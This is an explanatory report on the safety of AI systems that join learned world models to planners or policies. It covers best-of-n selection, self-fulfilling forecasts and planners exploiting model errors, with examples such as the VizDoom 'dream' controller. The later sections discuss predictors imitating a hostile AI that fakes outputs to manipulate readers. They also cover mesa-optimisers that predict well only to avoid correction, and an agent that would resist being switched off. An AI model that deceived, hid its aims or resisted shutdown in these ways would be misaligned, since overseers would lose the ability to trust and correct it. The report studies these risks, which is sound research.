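# The safety of AI systems that join a world model or simulator to an optimiser or agent

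## What is a system that joins a world model to an optimiser?

A world model is a learned program that predicts how an environment will change, usually given some action. An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the actions, plans or policies with the best score. Joining the two lets a machine test an action's predicted effects before taking it. In this report, a *combined system* is any system that uses a world model's predictions to choose actions, to train the rule that will choose them, or to approve actions that come from elsewhere. Such systems now play video games, move robot arms and train software agents. Their safety is a separate subject because a prediction that is harmless when only displayed can cause considerable harm when it controls a machine.

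The idea of planning with a world model goes back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them first. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton applied the same idea in Dyna, a program that learned a model from experience and then planned with it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this history. The name "world model" caught on with a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, that paper was the first to train a world model from images. Soon after, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learned its own model of each game and searched that model for good moves.

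### The parts and their names

Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. For questions of safety, the most useful definition is probably the functional one in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Under this definition, a world model builds an internal state from the observations so far and predicts what will follow a given action. The prediction may include the next observation, the next reward and a safety cost.

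The internal state is usually a *latent state*, a compressed description stored as a long list of numbers that people cannot read directly. Compression makes prediction fast, but it can also lose details without anyone noticing. MuZero is an extreme case, since its latent state only has to support good predictions about moves, rewards and the value of a position, and need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

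A *simulator* is a broader category than a world model. It covers anything people can run forward to imitate a process, such as a flight simulator with hand-written equations. A learned simulator that predicts the results of actions is also a world model. Wang and colleagues point out that the difference matters for trust, because a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its training data and on how far it generalises beyond them.

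A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and a world model as a mapping from a state and an action to the next state. The *objective* is the number that the optimiser raises if it is a reward, or lowers if it is a cost.

A world model takes a state and an action and returns a predicted state. Feeding that prediction back in with another action gives the state after that, and the resulting imagined sequence is a *rollout*. A *planner* is an optimiser that searches, at the moment of decision, for the actions whose predicted outcome best meets the objective. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a planner or policy takes consequences into account. If f is the model, s the current state and R the objective, a planner with a horizon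 of three steps looks for the actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ that maximise R(f(f(f(s, a₁), a₂), a₃)).

### A warehouse robot with eight plans

Suppose a robot stands on a tiled warehouse floor, holding a crate and facing north. The loading bay is one tile north and one tile west of it. The robot has two actions. *Forward* moves it one tile in the direction it faces, and *turn* rotates it 90 degrees to the left on the spot. With a horizon of three steps, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans.

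A camera on the ceiling photographs the floor. Given a photograph and an action, the world model predicts the next photograph. The objective gives 3 points, minus one for each tile between the crate and the bay in the last predicted photograph, counting along rows and columns.

One plan is *forward, turn, forward*. The model uses the real photograph and the first *forward* to predict a photograph with the crate one tile further north. It uses that prediction and *turn* to predict a second, with the crate on the same tile and the robot facing west. It uses the second prediction and the last *forward* to predict a third, with the crate in the bay. The crate is then zero tiles from the bay, so the plan scores 3. The planner evaluates the other seven plans in the same way.

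| Plan | Crate in the last predicted photograph | Tiles from the bay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward, forward | three tiles north of the start | 3 | 0 |
| forward, forward, turn | two tiles north | 2 | 1 |
| forward, turn, forward | in the bay | 0 | 3 |
| forward, turn, turn | one tile north | 1 | 2 |
| turn, forward, forward | two tiles west | 2 | 1 |
| turn, forward, turn | one tile west | 1 | 2 |
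| turn, turn, forward | one tile south | 3 | 0 |
| turn, turn, turn | at the start | 2 | 1 |

The planner takes the row with the highest score, which depends only on one predicted picture and one rule for scoring it. If a worker is standing in the bay and the model's picture doesn't include her, the plan still scores 3. It also scores 3 if the crate arrives upside down, since the rule only counts tiles.

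### Planning at decision time

A planner can try every plan when there are only eight. With ten steps there are 1,024 plans, and with twenty there are more than a million, so planners for real machines try only a sample of them.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a good example because it runs on a physical arm. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in hidden parts of a clip by predicting latent descriptions of them instead of pixels. They then froze that network and trained a second one on top of it, the world model, using under 62 hours of robot video. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a movement of the gripper.

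To set the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The system turns that photograph and the current camera view into latent states. It draws 800 candidate plans at random, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far each predicted latent state is from the goal's. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones around them, and settles on a plan after ten rounds. The arm carries out only the first action of the plan. Then the camera takes a new picture and the search begins again, so the system has a chance to correct for a bad prediction before the arm has moved far.

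Each action took 16 seconds of computing on a single graphics card. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, but grasped a box in only 25 per cent. These are respectable results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the system planned only a short way ahead. In the timed runs it looked one step ahead, and in the pick-and-place tasks people did much of the long-range planning by supplying photographs of two intermediate goals as well as the final one.

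### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

A planner runs a new search for each decision. The alternative is to do the searching beforehand and store the result in a policy. In the warehouse, engineers would start the model from thousands of different photographs, let the policy pick three actions each time, score the last predicted picture, and adjust the policy so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the world model used in place of the real warehouse. The trained policy goes straight from a photograph to an action, so the engineers can switch the model off. However, Wang and colleagues note that a policy can retain biases from simulated experience long after it has stopped using the model.

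*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent built this way at Google DeepMind. Its hardest task was to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes a practised human about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent trained only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game.

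Training had three phases. First, the world model learned from the recordings to predict the next moment of video given the player's actions. Next, the network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the model. During this last phase, an estimate of the reward still to come when a rollout ended let the policy take account of consequences beyond the imagined stretch, and a penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the imitated human play.

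Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of them. That rate is low, but no earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning from recordings alone, and practice in imagination clearly helped. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent of episodes, against 11 per cent for an imitation-only agent built on one of Google's vision-language models.

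The imagined environment can consist entirely of text. The Qwen Team trained a language model on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict, as text, what a computer would return after an agent's command. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven domains: tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop operating systems. An instruction can change the simulated conditions, for example by giving the machine only two gigabytes of free disk space and making an installation fail halfway. The team used the model to simulate about 4,000 environments for training agents, and reports larger gains from simulation than from training in real environments alone.

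### Judging another system's actions

A world model can also be used to test a controller. Suppose the warehouse's controller comes from an outside supplier. Before each move, a checking program can simulate the proposed plan in the model and allow it only if the crate ends up in the bay and no predicted photograph shows a collision. Alternatively, the warehouse can run the controller through a few thousand simulated shifts before deciding whether to buy it.

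*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator built on Veo, Google's video generator, to evaluate policies for the company's robots. On 27 October 2026, Google DeepMind released a research preview of Genie 4, a world model that generates interactive scenes users can alter by typing. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, as a rehearsal before real trials. Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, which for now limits how long these rehearsals can be.

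When a world model is used to test controllers, an optimiser is present as soon as the scores affect which controller is chosen. If developers try fifty controllers and keep whichever does best in the model, they have used the model to run a search, and they are part of the search procedure. Wang and colleagues set two conditions for such a test: the evaluator must be sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation, and the simulated conditions must cover those the system will meet.

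### One network for both jobs

The predictor and the policy, described so far as separate pieces, are often combined. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights can be used both to predict the world and to choose actions in it.

Dreamer 4 is already partly like this, since a single network predicts images, actions, rewards and the value of situations. Hafner and colleagues tried to stop these jobs from interfering with each other. Information about the current task can reach the part that chooses actions but cannot flow back into the part that predicts the future. Otherwise, a request for a diamond might by itself make the network more likely to predict one. They also trained the predictions on ordinary stretches of play, leaving out the extra successful ones, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". The shared weights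 stay frozen while the policy practises.

With language models, the world model and the policy can be fully merged. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training method to training a language model on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, and notes that in the language model, the policy and world model are the same model. In a second set of experiments, the Qwen Team deliberately merged the two by first training an agent to predict environments, which improved its results on seven benchmarks. The drawback is that a gap in the shared part can make both the predictions and the choices wrong, and then neither is much use as a check on the other.

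### Who is building them, and why

The best-funded new company built around this idea is probably AMI Labs. Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and had led Meta's AI research group for more than a decade, announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Within a month he was in talks to raise money for the new company, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company is based in Paris, was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money, and has investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI Labs describes its product as world models that let a system predict the consequences of its actions and plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail is a constraint that every chosen plan must satisfy, whatever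 its score on the task. The company also lists controllability and safety among its aims.

Others are close behind. *RoboJEPA* (2026) extends the V-JEPA 2 approach to a much larger mixture of robot data. On 11 November 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, an open-source model that takes a scene and a written description of an action and predicts the outcome as video. The chipmaker AMD recently bought one of the older start-ups, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, for $8.2 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

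Developers join world models to optimisers mostly for practical reasons. Real trials can be "costly, slow or difficult to reverse", according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), and simulated trials avoid these problems. A half-trained robot is a hazard to anything near it, and someone has to reset the room after each attempt. The Qwen Team puts less emphasis on cost than on control, since a simulator can produce on demand the difficult situations that rarely occur in real environments. Developers also hope that systems will plan further ahead, accepting a poor first step if it leads to a better result later. There is less evidence for this benefit, and Assran and colleagues found that prediction errors accumulate over longer rollouts while the number of possible plans grows rapidly.

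The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports an experiment on how well success in a world model carries over to the real environment. Researchers trained small language models to simulate text environments, let agents act in the simulations, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real versions. In tightly structured settings, such as simulated household chores, the replayed actions succeeded at more than 90 per cent of the rate the agents achieved when acting directly in the real environment. In an online shop the figure averaged around 70 per cent, and it was much lower for weaker agents. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle, because the agents were ready-made language models such as GPT-4o and none had learned over millions of rollouts what the simulator would reward.

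The builders of a combined system can measure the world model's accuracy on recorded data and check the objective for mistakes. Even if both pass, the system as a whole may still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues hold that accurate prediction does not by itself establish safety, because predictions affect the world only through the decisions based on them.

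## Is a predictor safe by itself, and what changes when something searches it?

A model that only predicts looks safe if harm comes only through decisions. A *predictor*, in this narrow sense, is a model trained only to forecast its data, with no objective about what happens in the world. A large language model is a predictor after its first stage of training, when it has learned only to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large set of documents. Some researchers think such a system is safer than anything that pursues a goal. Their case is good, but much of it depends on nobody searching the predictor's output for the best plan.

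### The case for prediction

The best-known version is Janus's essay *Simulators* (2022). Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, asked what kind of thing GPT-3 was, since it could write as a smuggler planning a route or as a critic of smuggling and seemed to have no stable aim of its own. Janus answered that people were confusing the network with the characters it imitates. The network is a predictor in the sense above, and Janus calls it a simulator. A *simulacrum* is a character or agent that the network imitates while it continues a text.

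A network that predicts text is distinct from the characters it produces, much as the laws of physics are distinct from a student sitting an exam. Those laws govern every movement of the student's pen, but a wrong answer is evidence only about what the student knows. Similarly, a network that produces a villain's lines will just as readily produce the villain's downfall if the story is heading there.

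The way the network is trained gives a reason to expect that it has no goals itself. Training compares the network's probabilities for the next token in existing text with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody samples from the network during training, so its outputs have no consequences that training could reward. Janus contrasts this with an agent that cared about predicting accurately, which would have reason to make the world easier to predict, to improve itself, and to stop people switching it off. Next-token training rewards none of these actions. However, Janus's argument assumes that the network has learned to predict and not to do something else, and the essay lists self-fulfilling prophecies and internal optimisers among its open questions.

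People get useful work out of a predictor by *conditioning* it, which means fixing part of the data and asking for the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation. The model infers which situations would probably have produced that text, and then what would probably come next. If c is the condition and y a possible outcome, the output follows P(y | c), which is proportional to P(y) × P(c | y), so ordinary outcomes that fit the condition dominate. A predictor trained on records of the warehouse, and conditioned on the crate being in the bay by noon, would mostly return a normal morning in which somebody put it there. An optimiser whose objective is to have the crate in the bay by noon gives no weight to how normal the morning is.

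Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is what a document with that title would probably say. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", after a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a full solution. In both cases the model produced a plausible document rather than the best available answer, which is frustrating for anyone who wants that answer but reassuring for anyone worried about extreme outputs.

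*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 post from the training programme AI Safety Camp, rates the risk from simulators by themselves as mild to moderate. In its example, a simulated share trader would mostly resist insider trading, as most people do, but might give way under enough pressure. A commenter objected that humans have goals of their own, so even a faithful imitation of a human isn't aligned with its user. The reply accepted this and limited the claim to the dangers of unbounded optimisation towards alien goals. The post expects more serious risks when somebody wraps a simulator in an optimisation process or builds one into it through further training.

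### One sample against the best of a thousand

The simplest wrapper of this kind is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs from the predictor, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, it is just the predictor. Developers routinely use the method with language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works out how far it moves the output away from ordinary samples.

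They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs that selection yields. It is measured in *nats*, and zero means no change.

The calculation is short. Rank every possible plan by its score on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the rank u. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That is also the factor by which selection changes the likelihood of a plan with rank u. The average of ln u over the winning draws is −1/n, so the divergence is

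ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Since e^5.9 is roughly 370, the winning plan is typically a few hundred times more likely under selection than as a single draw.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that different draws never coincide. If a predictor has just two equally likely outputs, the true figure never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long plans, which rarely repeat, the formula is close to the true figure as long as n is not too large.

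A divergence of 5.9 nats is mild in one respect, because best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times likelier. This limit follows from the formula Beirami and colleagues give for the selected outputs. But ordinary plans nearly disappear. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the other direction, averaged over ordinary samples, at n − 1 − ln n, which is about 992 nats for n = 1,000. At that n, a plan with the median score becomes less likely by a factor of more than 10²⁹⁷.

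In a hypothetical case, the score counts only speed, and one plan in a million gets the warehouse crate to the bay fastest by ramming a shelf.

| Samples compared (n) | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Chance of choosing the ramming plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63 in 100 |

A robot that makes a thousand decisions a day would ram the shelf about once in three years if it followed single samples, and about once a day if it followed the best of a thousand. The predictor is the same in both cases. A rare plan seldom turns up as a single sample, but a search will choose it if it turns up once and scores highest. Unusual plans also tend to get the highest scores, because ordinary plans get ordinary scores. People use search because some unusual plans are brilliant. But during a search, the predictor's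 tendency towards normal outcomes, which made conditioning reassuring, no longer offers much protection.

Best-of-n sampling is a gentle optimiser, because the predictor could have produced every candidate without a score to guide it. V-JEPA 2's planner is less constrained, because it starts from random plans and doesn't account for how plausible each one is as behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also move further from the predictor's usual outputs. In the standard form that Beirami and colleagues set out, the trainer subtracts from the reward a penalty for diverging from the original model, weighted by β. The ideal policy then multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. Dreamer 4 similarly penalises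 straying from human play, and the protection this gives depends on the penalty's weight.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even without a search, a prediction can affect what happens, because people read it and act on it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, "a prediction that brings about its own truth", and they think automation makes the problems with such prophecies worse. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its answers. If it forecasts a fall, the owners sell and the price falls. Even an owner who understands this is better off selling.

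*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, economists including Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts are correct even though they influence the outcome. A *fixed point* here is a forecast p such that the event happens with probability p after people hear the forecast.

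There may be several fixed points, and a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether its outcome is good. Suppose that a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a bank run leads to a run half the time, while a forecast of 99 per cent frightens so many depositors that a run follows 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which averages 0.69 for the first forecast and 0.06 for the second. A forecaster that compared its options by expected score would therefore choose the 99 per cent forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the general point that once forecasts affect outcomes, such scoring rewards a forecaster for making outcomes more extreme. Hubinger and colleagues add that, because dead people are easier to predict than live ones, highly predictable worlds are not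 usually good.

In 2019 Abram Demski wrote a parable about self-fulfilling forecasts made by an imaginary machine, the Predict-O-Matic. The best reply to this worry is that a predictor learns from records that stay the same whatever it forecasts, so training never credits a forecast for its effect on the world. Even if developers retrain the predictor on new data after each release, its forecasts may cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. The title of a reply by John Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, suggests another possibility, a machine that forecasts the world as though the machine were not part of it.

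The reply is convincing about training but less convincing about what happens afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on old records neither encourages nor discourages a model from taking its own influence into account. The records also contain many examples of people reasoning about the effects of forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes several ways a model could come to account for its influence without being trained to do so. For instance, it might learn to search among possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score.

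A forecast changes the outcome through people's response to it, so one remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. A dishonest forecaster could still steer people towards an action by misreporting what the alternatives would lead to. Hubinger and colleagues discuss another idea, which is to let a random number decide whether anyone reads the forecast, and then to ask what would happen if nobody did. They are pessimistic about it because other predictors might still react to what the model would have predicted, and the model might assign a higher probability to a tampered random number generator than to people ignoring a powerful predictor.

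This objection to the predictor's safety has the most evidence of the three, at least in its weaker form. Research on *performative prediction* studies forecasts that change their own targets. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise and release a model, and the population changes in response. For example, loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model until it stops working. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such effects as common wherever predictions concern people, and notes that firms with enough influence can steer a population towards whatever profits them.

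The effects can also mislead anyone who checks the model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population negates them. An app's forecasts could then look excellent on its existing users and fail on new ones. The paper proves limits on how well a model can generalise under such conditions, and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. It illustrates the limits with real data on using predictions to assign people to job training.

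All of this can happen even if the predictor doesn't pick its forecasts for their effects. The stronger claim, that a predictor would pick them that way, has been argued but not demonstrated. The weaker version is enough to cause trouble in a combined system, which is designed to act on its predictions. If engineers retrain the warehouse model on whatever the robot has been doing, the robot's policy partly determines the training data, and the places the robot avoids will slowly drop out of the records.

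### Predictors that imitate dangerous agents

A simulacrum can itself be an optimiser. Janus holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own capability. Hubinger and colleagues worry that people will get a dangerous agent without asking for one, by requesting work that is too good.

Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A model that infers the author from the quality of the work will likewise conclude that sufficiently strong research, code or plans came from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues think it could do so without any examples of a dangerous AI in its data, since it only needs to represent the possibility that one exists.

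Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile and very capable AI existing, and 1 in 100,000 to human researchers solving a certain problem within a year. If the AI existed, it could make a "solution" appear in order to manipulate whoever read it. If someone conditions the predictor on the solution having appeared, the hostile AI is about 100 times as likely an explanation as the human researchers, so the predictor should assign a probability of about 99 per cent to the AI being the author. It then writes what it predicts such an author would write. The imitation may be crude, but Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and nobody should follow that person's advice.

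Search increases the risk that a predictor's output imitates a deceptive agent in two ways. First, if each sample has an independent probability p of being such an imitation, people should expect about one in every 1/p samples. With p = 0.001, a thousand samples have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Second, best-of-n sampling keeps the most impressive sample, which is the one a hostile AI is most likely to have written. Hubinger and colleagues note that the risk may not grow this way if the samples are strongly correlated, because the model may already assign a probability near 0 or 1 to such agents existing.

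Long rollouts have a similar problem. Feeding a predicted year of research back in as the starting point for another year, as if it had appeared overnight, creates a much stranger situation than the first one, which makes a hidden AI a more plausible explanation for it.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. People could ask only about the near future, condition on events that would have held AI back, such as a disaster at chip factories, or train only on data from before capable AI existed. But these remedies are limited if the model's predictions assume that a hostile AI already exists, because such an AI could fake any observation people might choose as a condition. The most practical remedy is probably to request only work that people could plausibly have produced, since human authors are then a better explanation for it than an AI. This rules out work beyond any conceivable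 group of humans, which is much of what people want from advanced AI.

There is little direct evidence for this. Hubinger and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI that ended with an attribution to "an AI writer". They acknowledge that later training might have biased the model towards calling itself an AI, and when they asked who the author was at the start of the article, it gave a human-sounding name. This is some anecdotal support for the idea that a model infers its author from context, but the further claim that a predictor could imitate a hostile superintelligence still rests on an argument from probability theory.

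### An optimiser inside the predictor

The remaining objection is that a network trained to predict might contain what alignment researchers call a *mesa-optimiser*, an optimiser with an objective of its own. Training selects weights only by how well their predictions match the data, so any internal machinery that predicts well will survive. Developers can't train directly for a world model, only for a task that a good world model would help with, such as predicting the second half of a surveillance video.

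Training a network to predict could produce an optimiser inside the network. To predict what an engineer will do next, the network has to work out roughly what a competent engineer would do, which already takes some search. A program that works out the details of each situation as it arises may also be simpler than one that stores them all in advance, and training may favour simple solutions. In the worst case, the internal optimiser has an unrelated long-term aim and predicts accurately during training only because that keeps it in existence, so its error rate would look the same as that of a predictor with no such aim.

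There are also reasons to doubt that training would produce such an optimiser. Working everything out afresh is slow, and because training proceeds in small steps, it has to build much of the world model before an optimiser would be useful. A component that made worse predictions now to get easier ones later would immediately raise the error, so training would weaken it.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. Once a system has a perfect model of the world, predicting the next token is almost trivial to specify, while an objective such as satisfying human preferences is still complicated. A network therefore saves little complexity by adopting some simpler aim while appearing to pursue prediction. For this reason, they call prediction the easiest *inner alignment* problem they know of, meaning the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its trainers intended.

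Hubinger and colleagues also found a weakness in this argument. A predictor has to settle what counts as its source of data in new circumstances, such as which websites and which years it is predicting. A deceptive system could skip that step and work out whichever answer served its own aim, although that aim would still need to be specified somehow. It is hard to say which of the two is simpler, and they expect that finding out how trained models produce their predictions will require examining the models' internals, not more theory.

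Another reply comes from model-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents with an explicit world model. In a combined system with separate parts, engineers know where the world model and the value estimates are stored and how training updates each of them. On this view, a complete planner is unlikely to be hidden inside the world model, and engineers could probably guard against one. The bigger worry is the planner they installed on purpose, because its objective may be wrong. But this view depends on the design, and sceptics reply that planning and values may leak into the world model unless somebody actively prevents it.

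That reply gets weaker as developers merge the world model with the agent. The Qwen Team's merged agent, for example, has no separate world model that someone could check for an unwanted planner.

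## What happens when an optimiser searches a model that contains errors?

A planner can choose badly even when its objective is right, because it scores plans by a world model's predictions, and every learned world model is wrong somewhere. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome makes these errors more harmful than they would be if the planner met them at random, since a plan can score well simply because the model is wrong about it. *Model exploitation* occurs when an optimiser chooses behaviour that does badly in reality but scores well in the world model because of such an error. It can happen without an attacker, and without the optimiser representing that the model is wrong.

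### Why search finds the errors

A learned model is usually least accurate about situations that are rare in its training data. For robots, these tend to be failures, because most recordings of robot arms come from people demonstrating a task, usually successfully. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayWorld* that such recordings teach a video model little about slips, collisions and missed grasps, so it predicts success too often.

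*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, includes a case in which the video generator Wan2.2 was prompted to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton. Wan2.2 instead showed the robot grasping the carton and lifting it cleanly, and the video had no visual flaw to warn a viewer.

Selecting the plan with the highest predicted score favours plans whose scores are too high, even if the model's scores are too low just as often. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted scores are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The errors average out across all the plans, but the planner picks the one with the largest overestimate, and its predicted score is on average about 3.2 points too high. With only ten plans, the average overestimate is about 1.5 points.

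Real plans differ in quality, so some searching is worthwhile. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, describe the trade-off for planners that improve a plan through many small adjustments. They write the predicted cost of a plan as

predicted cost = true cost − optimism,

where optimism is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. An adjustment that reduces the predicted cost may reduce the true cost, increase the optimism, or do some of each. Once the easy improvements have run out, increasing the optimism may be the only way left to make progress.

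Errors also compound over a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake, a 100-step rollout is entirely correct only 37 per cent of the time. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause of accumulating error, which applies when a policy trains inside the model. As the policy changes, its actions drift from those in the model's training data, so the model has to predict the results of behaviour it has never seen. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that the policy's choices therefore determine which errors accumulate.

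### A controller trained inside a dream

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the paper that made the term "world model" popular. It uses a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player scores one point for every time step survived, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

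Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the player's action, and to predict whether the player would die. Together these networks formed an imitation of the game, which the researchers called a dream. They trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the dream. An evolutionary algorithm tried many variants of the controller and moved towards those that survived longest.

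In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, describes such an agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

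Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The predicting network gives probabilities for several possible continuations, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness is used to choose among them. At a temperature of 0.10, the dream was almost deterministic and its monsters never shot. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

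| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the best public leaderboard score of 820, although its results varied widely from game to game. Adding more randomness than that made the dream too hard to learn from.

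The experiment is often and rightly remembered as showing that adding noise helps, but the dream scores were highest at a temperature of 0.10, which was the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only by playing the real game. Such testing is easy in Doom but much harder with a robot that might injure someone.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Current world models are far larger, but planners still exploit their errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method, the round-by-round search that V-JEPA 2 uses. In one task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and the published world model DINO-WM predicts where its actions will take it. They executed the planner's current plan after every round of search, on 148 problems.

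The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. The predictions also became worse at distinguishing between plans, which helps to explain the decline. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was reflected in their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44 per cent, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error.

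Tian and colleagues ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. Exploitation is therefore common in these systems but not universal, and a developer can run this test to find out which group a planner belongs to.

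An ordinary error in the training data caused the Wall result. The pictures showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the stored positions showed it moving one. The model therefore underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, although its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner chose plans with oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82 per cent.

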